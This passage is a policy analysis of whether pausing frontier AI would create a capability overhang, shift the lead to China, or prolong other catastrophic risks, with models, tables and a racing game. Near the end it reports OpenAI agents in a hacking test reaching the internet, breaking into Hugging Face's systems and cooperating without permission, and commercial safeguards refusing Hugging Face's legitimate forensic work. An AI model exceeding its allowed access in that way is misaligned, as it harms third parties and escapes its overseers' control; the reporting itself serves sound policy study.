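If they are right, part of the apparent threefold yearly improvement in methods comes from scale. The Transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows with scale, so a series of Transformers that get larger each year but don't otherwise change would look more efficient every year, even though nobody had invented anything new. Multiplying fourfold compute by threefold methods then counts some of the growth twice. The jump after a year would be smaller than 12 times, and closer to 4 times if most of the apparent progress in methods came from scale.

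Barnett came to nearly the opposite conclusion about research itself. He listed 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two openly available models, and estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop each one. About half would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to eight of Nvidia's H100 chips and to the compute that trained GPT-2, a model from 2019. A quarter needed almost no compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

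His count leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and everything companies kept secret. The compute used to develop innovations has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so the same limits would block more of today's research. Still, his figures suggest that a ban on the largest runs would not stop progress in methods.

The Transformer suggests how both findings could be true. According to Barnett, its inventors used about a hundredth of the computing power of eight H100s. But most of its benefit appeared only when others trained much larger models. Researchers could similarly discover something during a pause, see little improvement in the small models they were allowed to train, and get most of the benefit after the pause.

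A new method might even look like a failure at first. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tested several techniques on models of two sizes. The techniques they had classed as dependent on large amounts of compute made the smaller model worse and roughly matched the baseline in the larger one. Others helped at both sizes, by up to 3.5 times in combination. A regulator who measured progress during a pause by testing small models could therefore badly underestimate the jump to come. But developers would also need time to find out which of their new methods worked at scale.

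Whitfill and colleagues offer a way to calculate how much a pause on experiments would slow research. In their model, methods improve at the rate

dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is the efficiency of methods and E is the compute used for experiments. The constant k sets the overall speed, β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. When experimental compute grows at a steady rate, so do methods, and halving the growth of all compute halves the growth of capabilities.

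In this model, a ban on large training runs that leaves experiments alone doesn't slow the improvement of methods. If the ban also stops experimental compute from growing, methods still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year. With β set to 1 for illustration, methods that used to improve 3-fold each year would improve 2.1-fold in the first year and 3.2-fold over two years, instead of 9-fold. Chips would still pile up, so a two-year pause would store up a factor of about 51 (16 × 3.2) instead of 144.

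The model's weakest assumption is that progress depends only on experiments, not on who thinks of them. It leaves out the possibility that AI systems speed up research on their own, while Amodei believes that AI has already begun to help build its successors. During a ban on training, companies could use the idle chips to run thousands of copies of existing models as researchers. If ideas are the bottleneck, methods could improve more than threefold a year, and a pause that didn't cover this work would store up a larger jump in capability than the simple arithmetic suggests.

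### Overhangs in other technologies

If overhangs are common, other technologies should provide examples. In December 2023, AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for cases where an important input, such as engines for vehicles, kept improving while people stopped using it at the frontier, and where progress then caught up quickly. In short, it found none.

In a discussion of the study, the closest case to a jump after a pause was the land speed record, which partly caught up after a gap, but its faster growth did not last. Few people put much effort into breaking that record, so it is weak evidence about an industry as large as AI. The American navy between the world wars followed a bit of a similar pattern, but the other great powers' navies did not, and the size of a navy depends mostly on the international situation.

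The study is evidence against the idea that technologies normally catch up quickly after a pause. But a reader at AI Impacts objected that most technologies are limited by research into them, which stops during a pause, while AI may be limited by compute, which gets cheaper even if nobody trains frontier models. The objection is a good one, but if compute gets cheaper by a factor of 1.3 a year, that alone would produce only a small overhang.

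The World Wide Web may be a better example of stored ingredients. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) explains that it spread so quickly because many people already had computers and modems. However, nobody had banned the web beforehand, and its spread shows that people can adopt a new technology quickly when the equipment is in place, not that developers could train a much larger model successfully on the first attempt.

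### One leap or several steps?

Developers learn from each model how to build the next one. AI Impacts argues that a very large training run would go better if the developer had completed one a tenth of the size a year earlier. Large runs are expensive, and a company that had never trained anything near the new scale would risk wasting most of the money. It would also have to choose among untested methods. These are reasons to expect developers to scale up in several steps after a pause, rather than all at once.

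The steps could still follow each other quickly. If a company covered a 12-fold increase in two three-month training runs, each about 3.5 times larger than the last, it would make up a year's growth in six months. That is worrying but not "overnight". Competition might shorten the process, because every company could start on the same day and the first to finish a much stronger model would gain a lot.

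### When a jump is worse than steady growth

A pause gives safety researchers more time with current models, but a fast catch-up gives them less time with stronger ones. Suppose that a month spent studying the models that would appear over the next year is worth w months with today's models. Without a pause, the year provides the equivalent of 12w months of research. With a one-year pause, followed by a catch-up lasting c months, researchers get 12 + cw. By the time AI reaches the same level, the pause has produced more safety research if

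w < 12 / (12 − c)

| Time to catch up after a one-year pause | The pause produces more safety research if w is below |
|---|---|
| Immediate | 1 |
| 3 months | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 2 |
| 9 months | 4 |
| 12 months (no catch-up) | Any value |

An immediate jump gives researchers no extra time, so the pause is useful only if today's models are better to study than next year's. If the catch-up takes six months, the critic is right only if the stronger models are more than twice as useful to study. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* similarly argues that people should start out sceptical that the rebound, a side effect of pausing, outweighs the main effect of giving researchers more time.

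That scepticism is reasonable for the next year's models, unless they are very close to superintelligence. In Bostrom's scenarios, a month of safety research after the system exists can achieve more than 20 months of it before. If such a system were due within the year, even a modest overhang would make it better to pause after building it than before, provided developers could study it safely. AI Impacts also thinks that time for safety research is most valuable near the end.

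According to the AI Impacts study of other technologies, a jump would also give society less time to get used to each level of capability, and society might lag behind for some time. Weaker models can provide useful warnings, as the attack on Hugging Face did for Amodei, and a jump could skip the models that cause accidents of that size. More chips would also add to the new model's power, because a developer with four times the chips could run four times as many copies of it.

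### Which pauses create an overhang

The assumed growth rates give an upper limit for each kind of one-year pause.

| What the pause stops | What continues | Largest stored jump |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Chip purchases and research on methods | 12 times |
| Large training runs and research on methods | Chip purchases | 4 times |
| Large training runs and chip purchases | Research on methods | 3 times |
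| Training runs, chip purchases and research on methods | Use of existing models | None |
| Public release of new models | Training, chip purchases and research on methods | None for developers, but a sudden change for the public |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that restricts both training and research on methods, and monitors chips. It would therefore store up a smaller jump in capability than a ban on training alone. AI Impacts adds that measures that make compute more expensive or slow the spread of ideas don't store up a jump at all.

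A pause on training can also end gradually, and AI Impacts suggests a ceiling on the size of training runs that rises over time. If the ceiling started at the old limit after a one-year pause and doubled every six months, training runs would grow no faster than the normal pace, however many chips developers had stored. If it doubled every three months instead, runs would take a year to catch up to the size they would have reached without the pause. Better methods would still improve the first new model under either ceiling. A regulator who thought methods had improved threefold could compensate by restarting at a third of the old limit. Gan also points out that developers could use much of the accumulated compute for safety research instead of a larger model.

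A gradual ending works only if the rule lasts long enough. AI Impacts lists several ways a pause might end suddenly: a government might let it expire, repeal it or panic over a rival's progress, or a court might strike it down. Someone proposing a long ban that covers only training should therefore explain what would happen if it collapsed in its third year, with all the chips still in place. Bostrom describes a worse outcome, in which a pause holds until dangerous models can run on ordinary consumer hardware and governments can no longer control them.

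## Check whether development would move to less careful developers

American officials have taken very seriously the risk that a slowdown would hand the lead to those who carry on. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that the US was only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts".

The argument from displacement has four steps:

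1. A careful developer slows down.
2. Its rivals do not slow down by as much.
3. They take the lead.
4. They are more dangerous with the lead than the careful developer would have been.

Suppose a careful developer has a 90 per cent chance of building superintelligence first. Its system would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and its rival's would have a 20 per cent chance. The total risk is then 11 per cent (0.9 × 10 plus 0.1 × 20). If the careful developer slows down and halves its own risk to 5 per cent, the total falls as long as its chance of coming first stays above 60 per cent. If the rival's system were no more dangerous than the careful developer's was before the slowdown, slowing down would not increase the total risk even if the rival always won.

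A critic who fears that the rival would lose control of its AI is arguing that the slowdown would be self-defeating. If the fear is instead that the rival would keep control and use AI to dominate other countries, the critic is arguing that this danger outweighs the slowdown's benefits, since the slowdown might still make an AI catastrophe less likely.

### How far ahead is the United States?

Most of the debate concerns the US and China. Epoch AI, using an index that combines many tests, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the US. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

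Those data end in December 2025, but most later estimates are similar. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that a US government testing centre put DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the best Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind and thought the gap was widening. NDTV reports that Britain's AI Security Institute thought the gap was narrowing, and put leading Chinese models four to seven months behind in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

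The choice of test explains some of the disagreement. According to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, the researcher Havard Tveit Ihle found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on tests with published questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions. Developers can train a model to do well on published questions, even without meaning to, so the longer gap is probably more accurate.

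By contrast, Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found the gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March. But a small difference in scores can take months to make up, so this is weak evidence of a short lead.

In December 2026, ChinaTalk published an analysis of what would happen to Chinese AI if the US slowed down. The author puts the US lead at about nine months. Seven of those come from Epoch AI, and the author adds two because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, whereas Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. The extra two months are a personal estimate.

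### Why a rival that learns from the leader slows down too

The lead would be longer if Chinese companies could not learn from American ones. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting compute rented abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute, that difference should put China about 13 months behind. The growth rates in the overhang example give almost the same answer, since a 16-fold difference takes 13.4 months to make up if effective compute grows 12-fold a year.

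IFP thinks that Chinese developers recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means prompting one model for outputs that can be used to train another (Toner 2026). 80,000 Hours compares the benefit to having four times as many chips.

Chinese companies distil on a large scale. Toner cites Anthropic's report that three of them used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* gives a later figure of more than 180 million messages in five months, from five companies. It is much harder to say how many months of progress this gains them. IFP relied partly on experiments by DeepSeek, and ChinaTalk admits that such evidence is scarce. In one case, a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's strongest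 model. This shows how much distillation can improve a small model, but not how close it can bring a large one to the frontier.

Subtracting the estimated 6.5-month benefit of learning from the US from 13 months leaves 6.5 months, which matches the published gap. But if China is really nine months behind, as ChinaTalk believes, then learning from the US has recovered only four of the 13 months. The author nevertheless suspects that the benefit exceeds 6.5 months. A nine-month gap and a benefit that large can both be true only if the US has advantages besides compute, such as better researchers or data.

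Chinese companies can also adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work, buy specialised training data more cheaply a few months later, or steal secrets. ChinaTalk calls all of this "drafting", a term for cycling close behind another rider to avoid the wind.

American companies now spend more than half of their computing resources on reinforcement learning and related techniques, in which a model tries different approaches until it finds one that reaches a goal. A follower can train on the successful solutions without repeating most of the failed attempts. If American companies stop producing stronger models, their rivals can still learn whatever they have not yet absorbed from the existing ones. To go further, the rivals would have to run their own experiments with far less compute.

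ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, seems to agree. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that he banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models, partly because copying Claude could keep narrowing the gap but would hardly ever let ByteDance surpass it.

Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* argues, by contrast, that distillation improves models only to a limited extent and that Chinese laboratories have made innovations of their own. If so, a US slowdown would slow them less. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* doubts that knowledge spilling over from leading companies can make up for even a tenfold difference in compute, partly because a company that learns of a new method still has to spend months training a model with it.

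American companies are also trying to stop the copying. Anthropic says its new defences have reduced data harvesting by 90 to 99 per cent. ChinaTalk doubts this will be enough, because resellers still provide access and a coding agent's actions remain visible even when the company hides the agent's reasoning. If the defences work, the American lead should grow, but Chinese companies will also depend less on American progress, so a slowdown in the US would do less to slow China.

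### How long a halt could the lead cover?

A simple calculation shows what a complete halt to American progress might do to the lead. It assumes that:

- China is the only serious rival and does not join the halt.
- Chinese companies working entirely alone would be 13 months behind today, and would go on improving as fast as the frontier does now.
- Copying always closes half the gap between what they could do alone and the best American model.

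If the American frontier stands still, Chinese companies working alone would reach it in 13 months. If they also copy American models, they would be (13 − t)/2 months behind after t months. They would catch up at half their usual speed because the model they are copying no longer improves. The table compares this with Chinese companies keeping their present speed.

| American halt | Lead if China keeps its present speed | Lead if China slows as there is less to copy |
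|---|---|---|
| None | US by 6.5 months | US by 6.5 months |
| 3 months | US by 3.5 months | US by 5 months |
| 12 months | China by 5.5 months | US by half a month |
| Indefinite | China overtakes after 6.5 months | China overtakes after 13 months |

A three-month halt would leave the US ahead in both cases. A 12-month halt would use up the lead in one case and exceed it in the other, so anyone proposing a halt that long has to argue that China depends heavily on copying. ChinaTalk's extra two months would slightly increase the US margin.

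The 13-month figure could be too short or too long. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that a gap usually means how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The follower may need a different amount of time to reach the leader's current level. For example, if export controls limited growth in Chinese effective compute to fourfold a year, making up a 16-fold difference would take two years. But Chinese companies might speed up by using AI to do research. According to CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, MiniMax already claims that one of its models assisted in its own training.

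If American companies kept buying chips during the halt, the resulting overhang would help them recover some ground afterwards.

A country that halts alone and indefinitely should expect to lose the lead eventually. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* suggests that strictly enforced sanctions could delay Chinese independence in chips until the late 2030s, but it also says that China will be in a strong position if AI doesn't dramatically speed up its own development until the 2030s.

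Most proposals would shrink the lead less than a complete halt would. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting what companies may use, such as compute or AI researchers, would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. If American companies could use only half their compute, their compute advantage over China would fall from 16-fold to eightfold, which is worth about 10 months instead of 13. If copying still closed half of that gap, the lead would shrink from about 6.5 months to 5. It would keep shrinking only if the limits became tighter or China's compute grew faster.

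Companies could instead keep building but wait longer before releasing new models. According to ChinaTalk, this would roughly preserve the lead and might even widen it, because rivals would have to wait longer for new models to copy. But the companies would still have the stronger models internally, so delaying release would do little to reduce the risk of a system escaping during testing.

Amodei wants democracies to slow down by no more than their lead, but it is unclear how long a lead they would need before starting. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the US would need to be. Nobody had a clear answer, and the implicit answer seemed to be "the larger, the better". Qian also argues that China's supposed advantages in talent, electricity and data would matter little during a slowdown. For example, China generates about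 twice as much electricity as the US, but the extra electricity does not help much without advanced chips.

### Rival companies, armies and hidden projects

Work can also move between companies in the same country, where leads are often shorter. Rodriguez argues that if OpenAI pauses for a month, its competitors gain about a month, along with some of OpenAI's customers, investors and researchers. A competitor that had automated its research might gain several months. OpenAI's safety framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections.

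OpenAI paused its largest training run for several weeks in 2026, so competition doesn't make every pause impossible. If one American company stops, the lead may pass to another that is about as careful. A rule that covers all American companies prevents development from shifting between them in this way, though it doesn't bind companies abroad.

Military programmes are harder for a slowdown to cover. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* found that researchers linked to China's army, defence industry and Academy of Sciences had done much of the published Chinese work on how to distil models without being detected. Any military project that relies on copying commercial American models would also progress more slowly if those models stopped improving, but a government that secretly funds its own frontier research would not have that problem. A ban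 that exempts the armed forces could therefore leave the most dangerous work to people whom outside evaluators cannot inspect.

Severe penalties might lead some researchers to work in secret. Smith (2026) reports in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that the US senator Bernie Sanders is drafting a ban on superintelligence with 20-year prison sentences for people who work on it. Such a penalty might deter most researchers, but those who carried on would have a strong reason to hide their work.

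Frontier development is hard to hide as long as it needs enormous data centres. People do evade existing export controls, but doing so on a large scale is difficult. 80,000 Hours describes four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers. It also reports a smuggling network that moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million in chips, which is only about 0.2 per cent of what Anthropic raised when it listed its shares. IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor compute abroad without other governments' cooperation.

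### Would a Chinese lead be more dangerous?

Amodei gives two reasons to fear a Chinese lead. The first is that Chinese projects would risk losing control of their AI, a danger American companies are working to prevent. The second is that if those projects kept control, the Chinese state could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

There is some evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Anthropic says these developers have released models close to the frontier without safeguards against misuse. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly warns in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that people who copy a model's capabilities may not copy its safety measures. But this danger already exists while China is behind. If American companies slowed down, there would be fewer new capabilities to copy, so unsafe copies of new models would arrive later.

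American companies have also had failures. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic has had similar but less serious incidents. These incidents weaken the assumption that an American lead is safe, though they don't prove that Chinese companies would be equally careful.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the US cannot simply stop while China continues, but complains that Amodei never explains what a lead consists of or how it becomes military power. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and drones. A Chinese model that is slightly better at mathematics would not let China defeat anybody, but a cyberweapon that American defences could not stop might. Anyone who argues from the danger of a Chinese lead should therefore say which capability China would gain and for how long.

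Bauschard also accuses Amodei of assuming, when he writes about China, that AI will remain an obedient tool of governments, although he warns elsewhere that people may lose control of it. The accusation is only partly fair, since Amodei's first reason is that Chinese projects might lose control.

A more serious objection is that a very large American lead could cause a war. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that China's leaders might move against Taiwan or sabotage the American effort if they believed American companies were close to human-level AI. Building an overwhelming lead before slowing down is therefore risky. Neither Bauschard nor Amodei estimates the probability of the conflict he fears, so comparing the two risks remains a matter of judgement.

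### When stopping is in a country's interest

Even if a Chinese lead would be worse, China might choose not to race for it. Critics of a moratorium often assume that each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests this assumption with a game in which two states each choose either to race towards superintelligence or to pause and make their development as safe as possible. A state that pauses can still win later, so the pause is closer to slow, careful development than to a permanent ban.

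The result depends on these variables:

- Δ is the front-runner's advantage in things such as compute, research and wealth.
- W is the winner's advantage. It runs from 0, where the loser benefits as much as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- C is the cost of losing control of superintelligence, which falls on both states.
- σ is uncertainty about the technology. The higher it is, the less a given advantage determines who wins.
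- s is the winner's chance of avoiding catastrophe, which is 1 if it paused and 0.85 if it raced.

A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both states. If the rival's safety level is s′, a state's expected payoff is

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C]

Racing makes a win more likely but adds a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if the racer wins. To find when a pause is better, let q be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and let B be (1 − s)/σ, which measures how much racing helps. In these two conditions, s is 0.85.

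If the rival pauses, a state should pause too when

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1

If the rival races, a state should still pause when

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × q − 1

The table shows the results when the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1.

| What the states do | Equal rivals | Front-runner has a 90% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.0 |
| Both race or both pause, depending on trust | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
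| The front-runner pauses and the follower races | Never | C from 1.0 to 3.7 |
| Both pause | C above 8.9 | C above 3.7 |

So racing is not always the better choice. Between equal rivals there is a wide range in which each would pause if it trusted the other to pause too, and an agreement with inspections might provide that trust. When one state is well ahead, its pause shifts development to the follower only if C is between 1.0 and 3.7. Above that range, the follower is too afraid of a catastrophe to take advantage of the pause.

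Even if the follower races, the front-runner's pause can make the world safer. It raises the follower's chance of winning from 10 to 33 per cent but reduces the chance of catastrophe from 15 to 5 per cent, because the front-runner is still likely to win and would do so safely. Between equal rivals, pausing alone raises the racing state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent and reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 15 to 12 per cent. A long lead therefore helps a country that wants to slow down alone, as Amodei believes.

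Some of the game's assumptions favour a pause. Every state that races runs the same 15 per cent risk, so the game leaves out the case many critics fear, in which the follower is more reckless than the front-runner. It also assumes that a state that pauses poses no danger. The thresholds are also sensitive to the inputs. Doubling σ to 0.2, for example, lowers the value of C at which a state should pause alone against an equal rival from 8.9 to 2.2.

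The harder question is what value of C real governments would choose. When the winner takes everything, C measures the harm of a catastrophe relative to the difference between winning and being dominated. Someone who thinks extinction is a hundred times worse than losing to China would pause under any of these assumptions, but a leader who thinks the two are almost equally bad would race.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control. They cite a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said that AI threatened humanity, and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks. Much of their evidence comes from the US and Britain, though, and reveals little about how China's leaders weigh the danger. Two of the researchers also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, and the paper has not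 been peer-reviewed. Smith argues that people worried about AI need to make China "properly scared" too. In the game, that would mean raising China's C until China would rather pause than exploit an American pause.

### The dispute over stopping alone

In autumn 2026, some people who wanted a worldwide pause disagreed about what to do without one. The blogger Scott Alexander argued against a strategy he called SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". As Mowshowitz quotes him, SURA means that companies worried about AI should stop building it even if competitors continue, their worried employees should resign even from safety work, and worried countries should restrict AI even if others race.

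Alexander supports a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. If it doesn't, he wants as many people as possible who take the danger seriously to work at the companies that build superintelligence. If those people leave, the race continues without them. He puts the overall chance of disaster at 25 per cent, but thinks a really good effort without a global pause would succeed more than 90 per cent of the time.

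Mowshowitz concedes that Alexander's strongest point is the need to prepare in case a global pause fails. He accepts that if everyone concerned about safety followed the strategy, a good outcome without a pause would be less likely. But he doubts that this settles what any one person or company should do. A resignation may do little damage to safety work while doing a lot to get politicians' attention. He also rejects the excuse that someone else will build the dangerous system anyway, arguing that people need a very good reason to help build something that might kill everyone.

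Some evidence suggests that resignations attract attention. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September with a warning that the companies were gambling with people's lives, and his post received 170 million views. Smith describes Amodei's call for pacing, published a few days later, as perhaps the most notable response. Amodei gave other reasons for writing it, so the resignation may have had less influence than the timing suggests.

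The two writers may disagree less than they seem to, because the effect of stopping depends on who stops. A company can probably replace one engineer who makes its models stronger, but losing most of its safety team could do real harm. Similarly, hardly anything changes if a developer far behind the frontier stops, but if the most careful of the leading developers stops, a less careful one may build the next system.

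They also disagree about how hard it is to make superintelligence safe. Oliver Habryka, who sided with Mowshowitz, found it "incredibly wild" to expect one country to solve the problem with a lead of 6 to 12 months. If Alexander is right that a careful developer would probably succeed, its quitting could be disastrous. But if superintelligence built in a race would almost certainly kill everyone, a careful developer loses very little by stopping alone, because it would hardly matter who won.

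## Estimate the defences against other catastrophes that would be lost

Even if every country joined a slowdown and it didn't lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities later, it would leave people exposed for longer to dangers other than AI. Bostrom expects that a superintelligence would help people counter new bioweapons, avoid wars and foresee the effects of large decisions, provided it does what they want.

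### The break-even rule

The argument runs as follows:

1. Engineered pandemics, wars and large cyberattacks are state risks, so the chance of disaster builds up every year.
2. Advanced AI that worked as intended would end or reduce them.
3. A slowdown postpones that AI.
4. So each year of delay adds a year of exposure.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' statements about AI risk into chains of reasoning, lists five people who argue roughly like this. They conclude that AI is more likely to save humanity from destroying itself than to destroy it. This doesn't follow, because AI could remove every other danger and still be more dangerous than all of them together.

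A delay also reduces the danger from AI, provided people use the time well. Waiting another year makes a catastrophe less likely overall only if

fall in AI risk > background risk that AI would have removed that year × chance that AI would go well

The last factor is there because an AI that goes wrong protects nobody. The estimate leaves out any background risk that AI would not remove, since people face it whether they wait or not.

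### Ord's estimates, converted to a year

The best-known estimates come from *The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, or about 17%. This includes human extinction and any collapse or tyranny from which humanity never recovers. According to Fodor (2020), AI accounts for about ten of those percentage points and engineered pandemics for about three, while other or unforeseen human causes account for most of the rest.

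| Danger other than AI | Ord's estimate for a century | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 0.034% |
| Unforeseen dangers of human origin | 1 in 30 | 0.034% |
| Other dangers of human origin, such as permanent tyranny or nanotechnology | 1 in 50 | 0.020% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
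| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001% |

The yearly figures add up to about 0.09 per cent, close to the 0.1 per cent Binder used as an illustration. Ord's estimates are personal judgements, and he thinks any of them could easily be three times too high or too low.

Suppose that AI would remove all of this background risk, and that launching it now has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If a year of safety work reduces that chance to 9 per cent, the delay removes one percentage point of AI risk and adds about 0.08 points of background risk, so it removes about twelve times as much risk as it adds. On these figures, a year's delay would be a mistake only if the safety work removed less than about 1 per cent of the danger from AI.

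The next table gives the AI risk above which another year of waiting is worthwhile. Below it, launching is safer.

| What AI would remove | Background risk removed each year | If AI risk falls by 10% a year | If AI risk falls by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times Ord's total | 0.91% | 8.4% | 48% |
| All of Ord's total | 0.091% | 0.9% | 8.3% |
| Half of it | 0.046% | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| Engineered pandemics only | 0.034% | 0.3% | 3.3% |
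| Nuclear war only | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

This argument therefore defeats a slowdown only if the background risk is much higher than Ord's estimate or progress in safety is very slow. Assuming that AI would remove all of Ord's total is also generous to the argument. Nearly 60 per cent of that total comes from "unforeseen" and "other" dangers, and nobody can say how AI would protect people from dangers nobody has foreseen. The "other" dangers include permanent tyranny, which AI could easily make more likely.

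Some of the estimates are out of date. Ord argued in *The Precipice Revisited* (2024) that the risk from climate change had fallen but the risk from nuclear war had risen. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire, and the largest funder of work on nuclear peace had withdrawn. He had originally estimated a fairly low existential risk from nuclear war because there was no known way for a war with current arsenals to cause extinction. Even if that risk were ten times his original estimate, it would add only 0.009 percentage points to the total annual risk.

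Averages over a century also hide when the danger arrives. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* points out that the largest risks apart from AI are mostly step risks from future technologies, such as synthetic biology that would let almost anyone cause a catastrophe. If that kind of biology is ten years away and protective AI is five years away, delaying the AI by a year does very little harm, because the AI still arrives first. If both are five years away, the same delay leaves people without protection in what may be the most dangerous year.

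The estimates so far count only catastrophes from which humanity would never recover. Ord says Covid may have killed more than 25 million people. One such pandemic every hundred years would average 250,000 deaths a year, less than half a per cent of the 62 million people who die each year. That would hardly change the waits in Bostrom's models. A 1 per cent yearly chance of a pandemic that killed a billion people would matter more, since it averages 10 million deaths a year.

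### How faster growth could lower total risk

Some economists go further and argue that speeding up is safer. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) start with a world in which the yearly chance of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. Total risk then depends on how dangerous each level is and how long people stay at it.

Suppose humanity has to get through twenty years with a 0.5 per cent risk of catastrophe each year, after which it is safe. Its chance of survival is about 90 per cent. If it moves twice as fast, it spends ten years in danger, and its chance rises to about 95 per cent. If it stops halfway and stays there, the annual risk continues, and catastrophe eventually becomes almost certain. But a one-year pause lowers the chance of survival by only about half a percentage point.

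The model gives no reason to expect the world to become safe, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a government that can give up some consumption to reduce the danger. As in Jones's model, people put more weight on staying alive as they grow richer, so they spend more on safety. Risk may therefore rise at first and then fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. The faster the economy grows, the sooner people are rich enough to want strict safety rules.

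This works only on certain assumptions. One is that the danger comes mainly from having a technology, not from developing it. If it comes from development, the result depends on how the yearly danger varies with speed. Suppose progress doubles in speed:

- If the yearly danger less than doubles, total risk falls, because people face it for half as long.
- If it exactly doubles, total risk stays the same.
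- If it quadruples, total risk doubles.

Safety policy can make faster progress less dangerous, particularly when one precaution covers many experiments. For example, monitoring wastewater for new diseases costs the same however many laboratories are working on viruses. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that this doesn't hold for protective equipment that each laboratory has to buy.

The argument also assumes that everything speeds up together, vaccines as well as pathogens. If dangerous technology accelerates while safety improves at its own pace, total risk can rise, and in one example faster growth makes an avoidable catastrophe certain. This matters a great deal for AI, because alignment research may need a fixed number of years however fast capabilities grow, and a slowdown at the frontier holds back one technology, not the whole economy.

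Finally, the government has to respond sensibly to danger. In a forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objected that fear of being conquered can lead countries to spend money on dangerous technology however rich they are. The race between the US and China suggests this is a real problem. According to a forum *Summary* of his work, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of the model made consumption the source of danger, whereas the worst risks plausibly come from technology. The 2024 version mostly addresses this by making the danger depend directly on technology.

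*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws a more cautious conclusion from models of this kind. It suggests that, other things being equal, safety may deserve more attention than faster growth, because societies care more about safety as they grow richer.

In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may easily be high. A safest rate above zero rules out stopping for ever, but it could still be lower than the present rate. They also say that their work is not an argument against regulating risky technologies. Some readers have still taken it as a case against any pause. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, goes too far in claiming that pausing merely prolongs exposure when the danger already exists.

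### Does AI protect people or endanger them?

The second step of the argument needs evidence that AI helps defenders more than attackers. So far the evidence is mixed, and the most famous incident of 2026 can support either side.

During a test of their hacking abilities in July, OpenAI's agents gained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) draws on both companies' accounts of the incident. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for the test, and its investigators concluded that an unreleased research model was mainly responsible. The agents also worked together without permission.

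Hugging Face then investigated with AI agents, which went through more than 17,000 records of the attackers' actions and identified the passwords and keys at risk. The safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked its requests, because they treated the real attack code in the evidence as an attack. The team finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open model it ran on its own machines.

AI clearly helped the defenders, but they needed it because another AI had attacked them. No outsider could use the attacking model, while the model that helped with the investigation was available to anybody. Commey cautions that the incident doesn't show that publishing more models would have prevented the attack.

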